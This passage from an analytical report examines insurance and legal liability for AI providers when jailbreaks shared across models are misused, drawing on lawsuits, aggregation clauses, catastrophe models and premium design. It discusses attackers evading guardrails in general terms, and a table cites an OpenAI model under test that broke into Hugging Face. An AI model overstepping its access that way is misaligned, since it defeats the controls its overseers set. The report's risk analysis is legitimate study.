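The court has not reached that question. In February 2026 it grouped *Raine* with other ChatGPT cases over the family's objection and paused them until a trial judge was in place (California Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026)). The group then had twelve cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The litigation was still under way when KQED published *Families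 Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* on 1 December, with no reported ruling on liability.

Even a win for OpenAI in *Raine* would be weak evidence of how a court would treat a shared exploit, because the person who broke the rules was the one who died. A jury can reduce damages for a victim's own fault. The patient in the hospital broke no rule and never accepted OpenAI's terms of use, so the provider could rely only on the attacker's fault.

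Lawsuits over harm to third parties are a closer guide. In February 2026 a gunman killed people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to Futurism, OpenAI had banned the attacker's account the previous June, but the attacker quickly opened another, which the company described as evading its guardrails. The province has also sued, alleging that OpenAI's leaders rejected a staff recommendation to alert the police (Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). If that is true, the evasion matters less, because the company knew about the danger before the second account existed.

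OpenAI first responded by asking the California court to dismiss the cases on the ground that they belong in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

OpenAI argued the merits in a Florida case over a shooting at Florida State University. It said it could not have known the gunman's plan and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In another case, a federal judge let a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself continue alongside a related state case. That suit includes strict liability claims, but according to Courthouse News, the judge ruled only on whether the state case would settle the federal one.

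Meanwhile, plaintiffs are citing weak safeguards in their lawsuits. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly for making unfounded claims of safety, and pointed out in their complaints that some guardrails are easy to circumvent (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). In another suit, a woman says she gave OpenAI the name of a user who was harassing her with ChatGPT's help, and that OpenAI did nothing (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

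A jailbreaker with a new account gives no such warning. Most of these plaintiffs rely on what OpenAI knew about one person, but victims of a shared exploit would have to rely on what a provider knew about the technique. Most jailbreak claims will fail if courts require knowledge of the individual, but hundreds could succeed if knowledge of the weakness is enough.

### Indemnities between providers and deployers

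The company that loses in court may not be the one that pays, because providers and deployers often agree to indemnify each other, which means promising to cover the other's losses. Typically the provider promises to pay if someone sues the deployer over copyright, and the deployer promises to pay if someone sues the provider over the deployer's own product. Providers also often limit what they owe a customer to the fees that customer paid in the previous year. A software firm that pays $100,000 a year for a model might therefore recover only $100,000 from the provider after losing a $10 million case.

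An indemnity helps only if the company that gave it can pay, and a small software firm can pay little more than its insurance covers.

That insurance may not pay out. Liability policies commonly exclude liability that the policyholder took on by contract and would not otherwise have had. General liability policies usually make an exception for certain agreements to cover another company's liability for injury or property damage, but errors-and-omissions policies may not. The firm could then owe the provider millions of dollars that its insurer refuses to pay, even if no court had found the firm careless. Before selling cover to a deployer, an insurer needs to read the deployer's contract with its provider as closely as the deployer's safety tests.

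### Whose intent counts

Insurers don't cover harm that a policyholder inflicts on purpose. California's insurance code forbids such coverage, and standard general liability policies exclude injury "expected or intended from the standpoint of the insured". Otherwise someone could buy insurance, burn down a neighbour's house and have the insurer pay for the damage.

A ransomware attack is intentional, but the attacker who intends it isn't the policyholder. California's supreme court applied this distinction in 2018 to a building contractor whose employee had sexually abused a student. The student sued the contractor for carelessly hiring and supervising the employee. The insurer argued that deliberate abuse could not be an accident, but the court held that it could be one from the contractor's point of view. An AI provider that fails to stop a jailbreaker is in a similar position, but is further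 removed from the wrongdoer because the jailbreaker doesn't work for it.

The bar would apply if the provider itself meant to cause the harm or knew it was practically certain. That would be hard to show for a company that had only been slow to respond. Moonshot's six weeks of silence after a warning might look reckless, but recklessness usually doesn't count as intent.

A provider that acts slowly could still lose some of its cover. If a jury finds that managers consciously ignored a danger, it can add punitive damages, which insurers in California and New York may not pay. An insurer may also refuse claims arising from a jailbreak that the provider knew about but didn't mention when it applied for its policy. British Columbia's allegation against OpenAI shows how easily a negligence case can become an argument about what managers chose to ignore. Stronger evidence that the provider knew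 of the danger makes it more likely to lose the case and less certain to be covered.

### Forty claims under one policy

If many victims have valid claims, the policy's aggregation clause determines how many events the insurer pays for. It specifies what the claims must have in common to count as one event.

A hypothetical provider has a policy with a $5 million retention and a $100 million limit for each event, and a $200 million limit for the year. The limits apply on top of the retention. A jailbreak leads to forty successful claims against this provider.

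If there are forty claims of $10 million each, the total is $400 million. If they count as one event, the provider pays the first $5 million and the insurer pays its $100 million limit. If they count as forty events, the provider pays the first $5 million of each claim and the insurer pays the other $5 million, for a total of $200 million from the insurer, which is its annual limit.

If each claim is for $4 million, the total is $160 million. The insurer again pays $100 million if the claims count as one event, but pays nothing if they count as forty, because each claim then falls below the retention.

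| Size of each claim | Total for forty claims | Insurer pays if one event | Insurer pays if forty events |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $400 million | $100 million | $200 million |
| $4 million | $160 million | $100 million | $0 |

The two readings cost the insurer the same when each claim is $7.5 million, because forty claims, each reduced by $5 million, then add up to $100 million. Below that size, the provider wants the claims treated as one event and the insurer wants them treated as forty. Above it, their preferences reverse.

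The provider may have to make conflicting arguments. With forty claims of $4 million, it would tell the victims that each attack was a separate crime by a stranger, but tell its insurer that all forty had a single cause in its own safeguards. The insurer, which often controls the defence, would have the opposite difficulty.

Whether claims can be combined can depend on the policy's wording, as the British bank Lloyds TSB found. Its sales staff had given about 22,000 customers poor advice on pensions, which cost the bank about £125 million in compensation. Its policy had a retention of £1 million per claim, far more than any one customer was owed, but it combined claims that resulted from a related series of acts or omissions. The bank argued that all the bad advice came from its failure to train the staff. In 2003 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the bank could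 not combine its claims, because each piece of bad advice was a separate act and a shared background cause did not make the acts a related series.

English courts read other wordings more broadly. An "event" happens at a particular time and place, whereas an "originating cause" can be a lasting state of affairs. If forty criminals use one jailbreak in forty cities, they have probably caused forty events, but a flaw in the provider's filter could be the single originating cause of them all.

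Courts in most US states look for a common cause, but New York's highest court took a narrower view in a 2007 case about asbestos insulation on General Electric's turbines. General Electric wanted to treat the claims as one occurrence so that they would reach its higher layers of insurance. The court treated each person's exposure as a separate occurrence because people had been exposed at different places and times. An insurer facing forty $4 million jailbreak claims would cite that case.

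Some AI failures will be easier to count than jailbreaks. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system on a production line, which passes a whole run of defective goods and leads to thousands of identical claims. Those claims all come from one fault in one machine, whereas a jailbreak claim also involves an attacker who separately decided to commit a crime. The Tumbler Ridge litigation had grown to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*, but they all involve the same attacker and the same alleged decision not to call the police, so almost any clause would treat them as one event.

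Trout and colleagues advise insurers to consider naming the unifying factors in their clauses. For jailbreaks, a clause might combine all claims from one technique used on one model before the provider blocked that technique. The date of the block is easy to establish, but deciding whether two attackers used the same technique is as hard here as in an exclusion for shared exploits.

A clause like this would also affect timing, because many claims-made policies treat related claims as if they had all been made at the same time as the first. A deployer sued two years after the jailbreak could then rely on its old policy, even if its insurer had excluded that jailbreak at renewal. But every later victim would share whatever remained of the old policy's limit.

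### Five providers, several insurers and their reinsurers

An aggregation clause in one provider's policy doesn't combine that provider's claims with another's. If a shared exploit hits five providers, at least five retentions and five limits apply, even if one insurer sold all five policies. The insurer may see the exploit as a single disaster, but no single policy limit caps the total it owes.

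Whether the misuse counts as one event also affects how much the insurer can recover from its reinsurers. In an example with invented figures, an insurer pays $100 million on each of five providers' policies. For each event, its reinsurance covers losses above $150 million, up to a maximum payment of $350 million. If the shared exploit is one event, the insurer bears the first $150 million and recovers the other $350 million. If each provider's loss is a separate event, every loss is below $150 million, and the insurer bears all $500 million.

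The reinsurer would have a reasonable argument for five events. Each provider designed its own safeguards and is liable for its own carelessness, so the victims' cases rest on five different failures. Those failures have in common the technique, or perhaps the forum post that spread it. The post might count as the cause under wording that refers to a common originating cause, but months of crimes by unconnected people probably wouldn't count as one event under wording that refers to a single event.

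Insurers can't assume that their reinsurers will count losses the same way they do. In a 1996 House of Lords case, the original policies combined losses by originating cause and the reinsurance combined them by event. The Lords held that the two terms meant different things, so an insurer could have to treat several losses as one when paying its customer but be unable to do so when claiming from its reinsurer.

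US courts treated the destruction of the World Trade Center's two towers on September 11 as one occurrence for some property insurers and two for others, depending on the wording each had agreed to. In 2013 an English court upheld arbitrators' decision that it was two events under a group of reinsurance contracts. The hijackers had a single plan and struck in one place within 17 minutes. Forty strangers using a copied jailbreak would have much less in common, so the harm they caused may be harder to count as one event.

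Indemnities can further increase the number of policies that pay. Suppose forty software firms each built a product on one provider's model, and each product led to one of the forty $10 million claims. If the provider pays them all and they count as one event, its insurer owes $100 million. If the contracts instead shift each claim to the firm whose product led to it, and each firm has a policy that covers such indemnities with a $1 million retention and a $25 million limit, the firms' insurers owe $9 million per claim, or $360 million in total. The harm is the same, but the clause that capped the provider's insurance has no effect on the firms' policies. An insurer that covered all forty firms would pay $360 million, and could recover from its reinsurers only if they agreed that the forty firms' losses were one event.

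## Can insurers model the worst year?

An insurer that covers AI providers has to estimate how much it could owe in a very bad year. Car insurers can judge this from past claims, but no insurer has claims from a shared exploit. An insurer of AI providers would need a catastrophe model, which cyber insurers already use to estimate losses from malware attacks and cloud failures far worse than any so far.

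### How a cyber catastrophe model works

The modeller starts with the insurer's list of policyholders and works out which technologies each one depends on. Scans from outside a company's network can reveal some of the products it uses. A technology that many policyholders rely on is a single point of failure, because one fault in it could lead to claims from all of them.

The modeller then writes a catalogue of possible events. Laux and colleagues explain that CyberCube describes each event by its attacker, the attacker's methods, the single point of failure and the resulting losses. The modeller must also give each event an annual frequency, such as once in 80 years, and a range of costs.

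A computer uses the catalogue to simulate perhaps 10,000 versions of the coming year. For each version, it draws at random which events happen, whom they hit and how much each policyholder loses. It then applies each policy's retention and limit, and adds up what the insurer pays. The modeller sorts the 10,000 totals from largest to smallest. The hundredth largest is the 1-in-100-year loss, and the fiftieth largest is the 1-in-200-year loss.

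Insurers can't get the frequencies from the simulation. In the earlier example of ten providers, the 1-in-200-year loss depended on whether a shared exploit had an annual chance of 0.4 or 0.6 percent. That loss is the fiftieth-largest annual total in 10,000 simulated years. A shared exploit occurs in about 60 of those years at 0.6 percent, which is enough to determine the fiftieth-largest total, but in only about 40 at 0.4 percent. Simulating a million years would make both results more precise without showing which frequency is right. Even a thousand years of real experience might not settle it, because the expected number of shared exploits would be six at the higher rate and four at the lower, and chance could easily produce a difference that small.

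### A published scenario and its numbers

Vendors keep many of the numbers in their commercial models private. *Cyber Realistic Disaster Scenario Development and Modelling* (Georgiou, 2024) describes a simpler model that the insurer Beazley, the reinsurer Munich Re and the broker Gallagher Re built together so that anyone could check it. The companies hoped to reassure investors that cyber insurers could survive a severe malware attack, so they had an interest in finding that the losses would be bearable. But they chose inputs close to the upper limit of what they thought technically possible.

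In Lernaean Hydra, the costliest of the three scenarios, a criminal gang combines hacking tools leaked from a government with AI-written phishing emails, which trick people into installing malware. The malware spreads by itself and encrypts files. It infects so many companies that the gang can't process the ransoms, so victims have no way to get their files unlocked. The first patches arrive within days, and most organisations have some defence within a week.

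The team sorted companies into seven categories by the quality of their security, then estimated how many would fall to the attack at each of four steps.

| Step | Companies exposed | Success against the best protected | Success against the worst protected | Best protected still affected | Worst protected still affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 75% | 10% | 60% | 7.5% | 45% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 75% | 60% | 80% | 3.4% | 27% |
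| Spreading through the network | 70% | 70% | 90% | 1.7% | 17% |
| Stopping the business | 100% | 70% | 100% | 1.2% | 17% |

To get the last two columns, multiply the share exposed by the success rate at each step and carry the result forward.

The interruption loss for an affected company is its daily revenue, times the share of revenue it loses, times its gross margin, times the number of days the outage lasts. Suppose a manufacturer earns $200,000 a day and is in the fifth of the seven categories. The team's figures for such a company are 83 percent of revenue lost, a 29 percent margin and an average outage of ten days, for a loss of about $481,000. The company also has to pay for investigating the attack and restoring its data. The team assumed that one in ten outages would last at least twice the average. Long outages matter because large companies buy insurance in layers, and an average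 loss might not reach the upper layers.

The team applied all this to 20,000 invented policies that resembled the global market, then scaled the result up to $14 billion of premiums. Insured losses were 247 percent of premiums, or about $35 billion. About half of the losses came from companies where the attackers got in but never stopped the business. A second scenario, a malicious update from a leading software supplier, cost 200 percent of premiums. The third, an attack on industries such as energy and manufacturing, caused some of the longest outages but cost only 92 percent of premiums because it hit few insured companies.

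Beazley's claims data helped the team estimate costs and outage lengths, but the share of companies hit came from expert judgement. Raising that share by half raises the estimated loss by half. The team didn't assign probabilities to the scenarios because it thought they would only create "an illusion of sophistication".

Two of the team's omissions make the model a poor fit for shared exploits. The team left out legal costs as too small to matter, which is reasonable for an outage at the policyholder's own business, but legal costs and damages would be nearly the whole loss for a provider sued by third parties. The team also left out ransomware campaigns in which several groups manually attack different targets over a long period, treating them as ordinary claims. Misuse of a shared exploit would look much like such a campaign.

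Some published scenarios estimate harm to the whole economy rather than insurers' losses. Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies put the cost of an attack on a major payments system at $3.5 trillion over five years. By Georgiou's figures, insurers would pay $1.1 trillion, less than a third of that, if every cyber policy in the world reached its limit.

### How far the models disagree

In July 2024, CyberCube said its model showed losses of up to 234 percent of premiums at the 1-in-200-year level. *Into the Cyberverse*, an April 2025 report by the reinsurance broker Howden Re, put the figure at 263 percent of $15.85 billion in premiums, or about $42 billion. Georgiou's team found its own results broadly similar to the extreme years in commercial models.

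The three results are less independent than they appear. Howden Re used CyberCube's model with its own adjustments, and Georgiou's team set out to describe an extreme year. Guy Carpenter, another reinsurance broker, reports in *A Closer Look* (2024) that vendors' models disagree more about moderately bad years than about the worst ones. This is surprising, because only the moderately bad years have any data. The models may agree about the worst years just because the modellers share assumptions.

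Howden Re matched several sizes of catastrophe loss for the whole cyber insurance industry to how often its version of the model produces them.

| Catastrophe losses in one year | Share of premiums | Expected frequency |
|---|---|---|
| $2.5 billion | 16% | 1 year in 9 |
| $5 billion | 32% | 1 year in 15 |
| $10 billion | 63% | 1 year in 37 |
| $15 billion | 95% | 1 year in 78 |

Real losses have stayed below the top row. According to Howden Re, NotPetya cost cyber insurers 7 percent of that year's premiums, and the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 cost 4 percent. If both had happened in the same year, their combined loss would have been only a 1-in-8-year loss.

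Insurers may leave the market after a year less severe than the worst one. Howden Re's *Cygenesis* (2026) estimates that catastrophe losses of around 40 percent of premiums would hit cyber insurers about as hard as 2005, the year of Hurricane Katrina, hit property insurers. In its version of the model, such losses occur once every 10 to 18 years. Ten reinsurers hold about 87 percent of the cyber reinsurance market, so if one or two withdrew, cover could quickly become scarce. The AI liability market is newer and smaller, so a smaller loss would presumably disrupt it.

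### What the CrowdStrike outage tested

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled or delayed more than 7,000 flights. Modellers published loss estimates within about two weeks, which makes the outage a useful check on their methods.

| Modeller | Early estimate | What it measured |
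|---|---|---|
| Property Claim Services | at least $250 million | Insured losses |
| Guy Carpenter | $300 million to $1 billion | Insured losses |
| CyberCube | $400 million to $1.5 billion | Insured losses |
| Parametrix | $540 million to $1.08 billion | Insured part of large US companies' losses |
| Guidewire Cyence | $1 billion to $3 billion | All economic losses, insured or not |

The Property Claim Services figure comes from Carrier Management (2024), and the Parametrix range from Insurance Journal's *Guy Carpenter* (2024). Howden Re's later figure of 4 percent of premiums is roughly $600 million, within the ranges that Guy Carpenter, CyberCube and Parametrix gave. A year after the CrowdStrike outage, people in the industry called its financial effect negligible but also a "close call", according to Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike’s outage, one year on*.

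The insured loss from the CrowdStrike outage was small compared with the disruption. Parametrix put direct losses at $5.4 billion for Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft, and expected insurers to pay only 10 to 20 percent of that (Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*). Guy Carpenter gives several reasons. CrowdStrike released a fix in about an hour, so many companies recovered before their policies' waiting periods of 4 to 12 hours had passed. Nobody had stolen or encrypted any data, so there was no ransom to pay and little to investigate or restore. Fewer than 1 percent of companies with cyber insurance were affected. The update also went out during the working day in Asia, and a fix was ready before most US offices opened.

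The early estimates of losses from the CrowdStrike outage were fairly good, but the outage was easy to model. Modellers knew the cause, could look up which policyholders used CrowdStrike, and had Microsoft's count of the affected computers. Even so, their estimates of insured losses ranged from $300 million to $1.5 billion. The insurer Coalition estimated that US policyholders lost up to $960 million, but said the figure would be $270 million or less if it assumed that a smaller share of systems was hit (Reinsurance News).

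The outage also slightly supports the modelled frequency of smaller events. CyberCube expected a loss of this size once every two to six years. Howden Re's list of major events from 2017 to 2024 includes two that cost at least 4 percent of premiums, or one every four years. But two events this small can't confirm an estimate for a loss fifty times as large.

Few of the things that limited the CrowdStrike loss would help with a shared exploit. A quick fix would prevent further misuse, but liability policies have no waiting period, so losses from even a brief period of misuse could be covered. The attackers would also be trying to do damage, and their victims would be much harder to identify in advance than CrowdStrike's customers were.

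Guy Carpenter counts five mid-sized cyber events between May 2023 and August 2024, which it calls "Kitty Cats". Several in one policy year could together cost insurers more than 10 percent of premiums. Losses from jailbreaks may add up in the same way, so an insurer that prepared only for one very large shared exploit could overlook the danger of four or five smaller ones in the same year.

### CyberCube's six families of AI events

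CyberCube took a first step towards a catastrophe model for AI when Laux and colleagues sorted possible events into six families.

| Family | What goes wrong | One of CyberCube's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Media, regulatory and protected information | The way a company built its AI breaks the law | Authors' copyright suit against Anthropic |
| 2. Output generation failure | AI gives a person bad information | Deloitte's report for the Australian government, with invented citations |
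| 3. Automated decision failure | AI takes a harmful action itself | An OpenAI model under test that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face |
| 4. AI physical perils | An accidental or malicious use of AI causes physical harm | A fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot |
| 5. Adversarial exploitation | Attackers use AI to exploit people or machines | A deepfake video call that cost the engineering firm Arup about $25.6 million |
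| 6. Supply chain and dependency failure | A model or another part of the AI supply chain fails or becomes unavailable | The suspension of Claude Fable 5 |

None of CyberCube's families explicitly includes a jailbreak that works on several providers' models. Jailbreaking appears in the fifth family. CyberCube notes there that some attacks hit one organisation, while others, such as AI-enabled worms, could hit many at once. The sixth family includes failures that affect every user of one model. A shared exploit would combine an attack from the fifth family with a wider accumulation of losses than the sixth describes. If someone used the exploit to make a pathogen, the harm would belong in the fourth family. An insurer that assigned each event to a single family could therefore underestimate the exploit or miss it.

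The framework has no frequencies or loss amounts, so it can't yet produce a 1-in-200-year loss. CyberCube also admits it lacks data for the mapping step. A scan can show that a company uses Claude, but not what the company uses it for or which other systems it has connected. Even complete data on these points would help estimate only deployers' exposure to particular models. To model a shared exploit, CyberCube would also need to know how often a jailbreak of one provider's model works on another's.

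CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026) responded to Anthropic's decision to limit Claude Mythos Preview to selected technology and security firms. The model is very good at finding unknown software flaws. CyberCube expects such models to help attackers at every step, most of all in turning a flaw into a working exploit. They also give advanced methods to people who previously lacked them. Defenders benefit too, and the firm was still studying which side gains more.

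CyberCube's catastrophe model has a "High" frequency mode for periods when attacks become easier or attackers less inhibited. The firm thinks both may now be true. The mode lets an insurer see how much worse its results would be, but the insurer still has to decide whether to use it.

CyberCube also estimates how far a year's claims could exceed an insurer's plan. It gives a 25 percent chance that claims as a share of premiums will rise by 10 percentage points, a 10 percent chance of a 20-point rise, and a few percent chance of a 30-point rise. In 2019, a wave of ransomware raised the US industry's average by 30 points. Insurers collectively recognised the problem only when they saw their annual results early in 2020. One such year doesn't prove that CyberCube's odds are too low, but it shows how long insurers can miss a change in attackers' behaviour, even when claims arrive quickly instead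 of taking years, as liability claims do.

### A loss estimate for a shared exploit

Without a full model, an insurer can still estimate the cost of a single shared exploit by multiplying five numbers:

loss to providers = providers reached × days until patched × damaging uses per day at each × loss per use × share recovered from providers

Suppose a jailbreak works on three providers' models for five days, and people use it to cause harm 200 times a day on each provider's models. If each of those 3,000 uses causes $200,000 of harm, the total is $600 million. If victims recover a quarter of that from the providers, the providers owe $150 million, about a quarter of what the CrowdStrike outage cost insurers. If the providers instead take fifty days to block the jailbreak, they owe $1.5 billion.

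| Input | Value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Providers reached | 3 | Some: tests have found jailbreaks that work on two weaker models, but nobody has published how often jailbreaks of the strongest models transfer |
| Days until patched | 5 | A few cases: at most 18 days for Fable 5, and six weeks of silence from Moonshot |
| Damaging uses per day | 200 | A guess |
| Loss per use | $200,000 | Insurers have claims data on ransomware and fraud, but not on cases that involved a jailbreak |
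| Share recovered | one quarter | A guess, since no US court appears to have decided such a case |

Because the inputs multiply, their errors do too. Suppose each of the five could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If all five were too high, the true loss would be $150 million divided by 32, or less than $5 million. If all five were too low, it would be $4.8 billion. Independent errors will partly cancel. Their variances add on a logarithmic scale, so the typical error in the result is a factor of 2^√5, or about 4.7. That still leaves a range from about $32 million to $700 million.

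The number of damaging uses is the weakest input. Providers could count from their logs how often a jailbreak worked, but not how often someone then hurt anybody. The daily number is also likely to rise as news of the jailbreak spreads. Suppose it starts at ten at each provider and doubles every day. After five days each provider has had 310 damaging uses, and after ten days 10,230. Doubling the delay then multiplies the harm by 33 instead of two. The number would soon stop doubling because there are only so many criminals, but the example shows how much harm a fix in the first few days might prevent.

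A few uses can also cause most of the loss behind an average. If 199 uses out of 200 cost $10,000 each and the other costs $38 million, the average is almost $200,000. Of the 3,000 damaging uses, 15 would then account for $570 million of the $600 million. The providers' bill would depend almost entirely on whether courts held them liable in those 15 cases. Courts would rule very differently on a fraud against a retired teacher and a shutdown of a hospital, so a single recovery rate of one quarter could be badly wrong.

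Some of the inputs are also correlated. A provider that leaves a known jailbreak working for fifty days looks more careless than one that blocks it in five, so victims will probably recover a larger share of the damage from it. If the share rises from a quarter to a half, the loss at fifty days is $3 billion, twenty times the loss at five days. A modeller who drew the delay and the share independently would simulate too few of these very bad years.

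Policy limits make the insurers' share of the loss much easier to predict. Suppose the three providers owe equal amounts, each has a retention of $10 million and a limit of $50 million, and each provider's claims count as one event. At five days each provider owes $50 million, and the insurers pay $40 million of it, or $120 million in all. At fifty days each owes $500 million, but the insurers pay only their $50 million limits, or $150 million. Their payments rise by a quarter when the loss rises tenfold. An insurer with low limits can know its maximum loss on these policies without a catastrophe model. It needs one mainly to set a price or to decide whether it can afford to raise the limits.

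Adding up limits doesn't work as well for deployers. An insurer may have sold them thousands of policies, many with silent coverage, and the limits would add up to far more than any plausible loss.

### Why past frequencies are a poor guide

To turn the loss estimate into a 1-in-200-year loss, an insurer needs to know how often shared exploits happen. Insurers have little evidence so far, because ChatGPT appeared only four years ago and no shared exploit has led to a major loss since. If the annual chance of such a loss had been constant, four years without one would rule out only a chance above about 53 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

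The assumption of a constant chance is doubtful because attackers respond to defences, whereas a hurricane doesn't change course when a town builds a sea wall. Georgiou quotes the Geneva Association's description of cyber risk as "an anthropogenic peril", meaning one that people cause. The harm depends on what attackers want and can afford, and on how their victims react. If every provider blocked today's jailbreaks, attackers would look for new ones or download an open-weight model. If one gang made $50 million from a shared exploit, others would start searching for the next. Several bad years in a row could therefore follow a quiet decade, but most catastrophe models of natural hazards treat events as largely independent.

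Past claims are also a poor guide to future losses because AI capabilities are rising, as is the case when insuring AI agents. Rising capabilities tend to increase losses and better defences tend to reduce them, and nobody can tell from past losses which effect will be larger.

Georgiou's team says that an extreme scenario with no probability attached is enough for managing risk, but not for setting prices. An insurer could use the five-number estimate in the same way, checking whether it could survive fifty days of misuse at three providers and cutting its limits if not. The premium would still depend on someone's judgement of how often such misuse happens.

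## Can premiums pay providers to build stronger safeguards?

An insurer can set a premium once it has even a rough estimate of how often shared exploits will occur. A provider deciding whether to spend more on its safeguards will want to know how much that would lower its premium.

### What a premium has to cover

Leaving out expenses, a premium has to cover the claims the insurer expects to pay and the return that investors want on its risk capital. If the insurer holds enough capital to bridge the gap between its expected claims and its 1-in-200-year loss, the formula is:

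premium = expected claims + cost of capital × (1-in-200-year loss − expected claims)

In the earlier example, ten providers each have a 2 percent annual chance of a $500 million claim, and one insurer covers them all in full. Suppose investors want a 10 percent annual return on their capital.

| | Independent losses | Fully shared losses |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $100 million | $100 million |
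| 1-in-200-year loss | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| Risk capital | $900 million | $4.9 billion |
| Yearly cost of that capital | $90 million | $490 million |
| Total premium | $190 million | $590 million |
| Premium per provider | $19 million | $59 million |
| Total premium if one provider becomes immune | $181 million | $531 million |

In the last row, one provider builds safeguards that stop every jailbreak. If losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million less in claims. Its 1-in-200-year loss stays at $1 billion, because two or more of the other nine providers will still have claims in 1.3 percent of years. The insurer needs slightly more capital to cover the wider gap between expected claims and that loss. The extra capital costs $1 million, so the total premium falls by $9 million.

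If losses are fully shared, a provider whose safeguards hold reduces the cost of the bad year from $5 billion to $4.5 billion. The insurer saves $10 million in expected claims and $49 million in capital costs, so the total premium falls by $59 million. Correlation makes those safeguards more valuable because they remove a claim from the year that determines how much capital the insurer needs.

An uninsured provider would have no reason to care whether its competitors failed at the same time, because becoming immune would save it an average of $10 million a year either way. A well-designed premium could give providers a reason to avoid failing together.

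### Who gets the saving

The insurer still has to decide whose premium to cut. If it divides the total premium equally, each of the ten providers pays $53.1 million after one becomes immune. The immune provider saves $5.9 million, and its nine competitors, which did nothing, save $53.1 million in total.

To give the whole saving to the provider that earned it, the insurer needs marginal pricing, which charges each client what that client adds to the insurer's total cost. If losses are fully shared, ten marginal premiums of $59 million add up to the required $590 million. If losses are independent, the ten premiums add up to only $90 million of the required $190 million, and the insurer has to collect the other $100 million another way.

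Pricing each client on its own expected claims is not enough. In the version of the example where a shared exploit accounts for 0.6 percentage points of each provider's 2 percent risk and unrelated causes account for 1.4 points, the 1-in-200-year loss is still $5 billion. The total premium is therefore again $590 million, or 5.9 times expected claims. One provider could make either of two improvements, each cutting its risk by 0.6 points.

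| Improvement by one provider | Fall in expected claims | Fall in the insurer's total cost | Discount if the premium is always 5.9 times expected claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the shared exploit | $3 million | $52.7 million | $17.7 million |
| Removes 0.6 points of unrelated risk | $3 million | $2.7 million | $17.7 million |

Blocking the shared exploit is worth almost twenty times as much to the insurer as the other improvement, yet both earn the same discount. Trout and colleagues sketch a formula that multiplies expected losses by a loading for accumulation risk. If an insurer used the same loading for every client, it would still give both improvements the same discount.

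Xu and colleagues propose a formula with a similar weakness. It adds a charge based on the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases, but calculates this for each insured risk separately. Each of the ten providers has an average loss of $200 million in its own worst 5 percent of years, so the formula would charge it the same amount whether or not the other nine have claims at the same time. Xu and colleagues rely on limits, exclusions and reinsurance to handle losses from a shared failure.

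Marginal pricing could also reward a provider for having different safeguards from its competitors, even if they were no stronger. A provider with an unusual filter might suffer just as many jailbreaks a year, but in different weeks and from different techniques. To price this difference, an insurer would need the missing figures on how often jailbreaks transfer between providers.

The 1-in-200-year measure also distorts the reward for better safeguards. If safeguards at every provider cut the annual chance of the shared exploit from 0.6 to 0.4 percent, the 1-in-200-year loss falls to $1 billion and the total premium falls from $590 million to $181 million. A further cut from 0.4 to 0.2 percent lowers the premium by only another $9 million, although it prevents just as much harm. An insurer could make the premium fall more gradually by basing its capital on the average loss across its worst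 years.

### How small the saving is in practice

The $500 million policies in this example are ten times as large as the largest standalone AI policy on sale, which covers up to $50 million. With a $50 million policy, every amount in the calculation is a tenth as large, so a provider that became immune would save at most $5.9 million a year. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing of 2 November, or about $5.9 million every 46 minutes.

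Stronger safeguards can easily cost more than that, because they may also block more harmless requests, as Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 did. Suppose a stricter filter drives away customers who bring in 0.1% of revenue. A provider with revenue of $17 billion a quarter would lose $68 million in sales a year, compared with a premium saving of $5.9 million under a $50 million limit or $59 million under full cover. The true loss would be smaller, because the provider would no longer pay to serve those customers, but the premium saving would rarely be enough to change the decision of a provider this size. It could be enough for a provider with revenue of $100 million a year, for which $5.9 million is a large sum.

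A low limit also changes which harms a provider is paid to prevent. For example, a provider might have a 2 percent annual chance of a $50 million ransomware claim and a 0.01 percent annual chance that someone uses its model to start an outbreak costing $100 billion. The expected harm is $1 million a year from the ransomware and $10 million a year from the outbreak. With a $50 million limit, the insurer expects to pay $1 million a year for the ransomware and $5,000 a year for the outbreak. Preventing the outbreak would therefore avoid ten times as much expected harm as preventing the ransomware, but save the insurer only 1/200 as much.

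The provider still owes whatever exceeds the policy's limit, but few providers could pay for most of the damage from that outbreak. The premium gives providers the weakest incentive to prevent the misuse that people worry about most.

### Fixes that would also protect competitors

If the provider that became immune gave its fix to the other nine, and all ten were then immune, nobody would need to pay premiums for jailbreak insurance. The table shows what the first provider saves each year when losses are fully shared and insurance covers them in full.

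| How the insurer sets premiums | The provider keeps the fix | The provider shares the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Equal premiums | $5.9 million | $59 million |
| Marginal premiums | $59 million | $59 million |

Marginal pricing gives a provider ten times as much incentive to build the fix but none to share it. By sharing, the provider would even lose a premium advantage of $59 million a year over its competitors. Equal premiums reward a provider very little for being safer than its competitors but a good deal for making everyone safer.

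Neither method settles who pays for the fix. If developing and maintaining it costs $100 million a year, the ten providers together gain because they save $590 million. But the provider that does the work saves only $59 million and loses money, so each of the ten would be better off if a competitor did it.

### Cost to jailbreak as a rating factor

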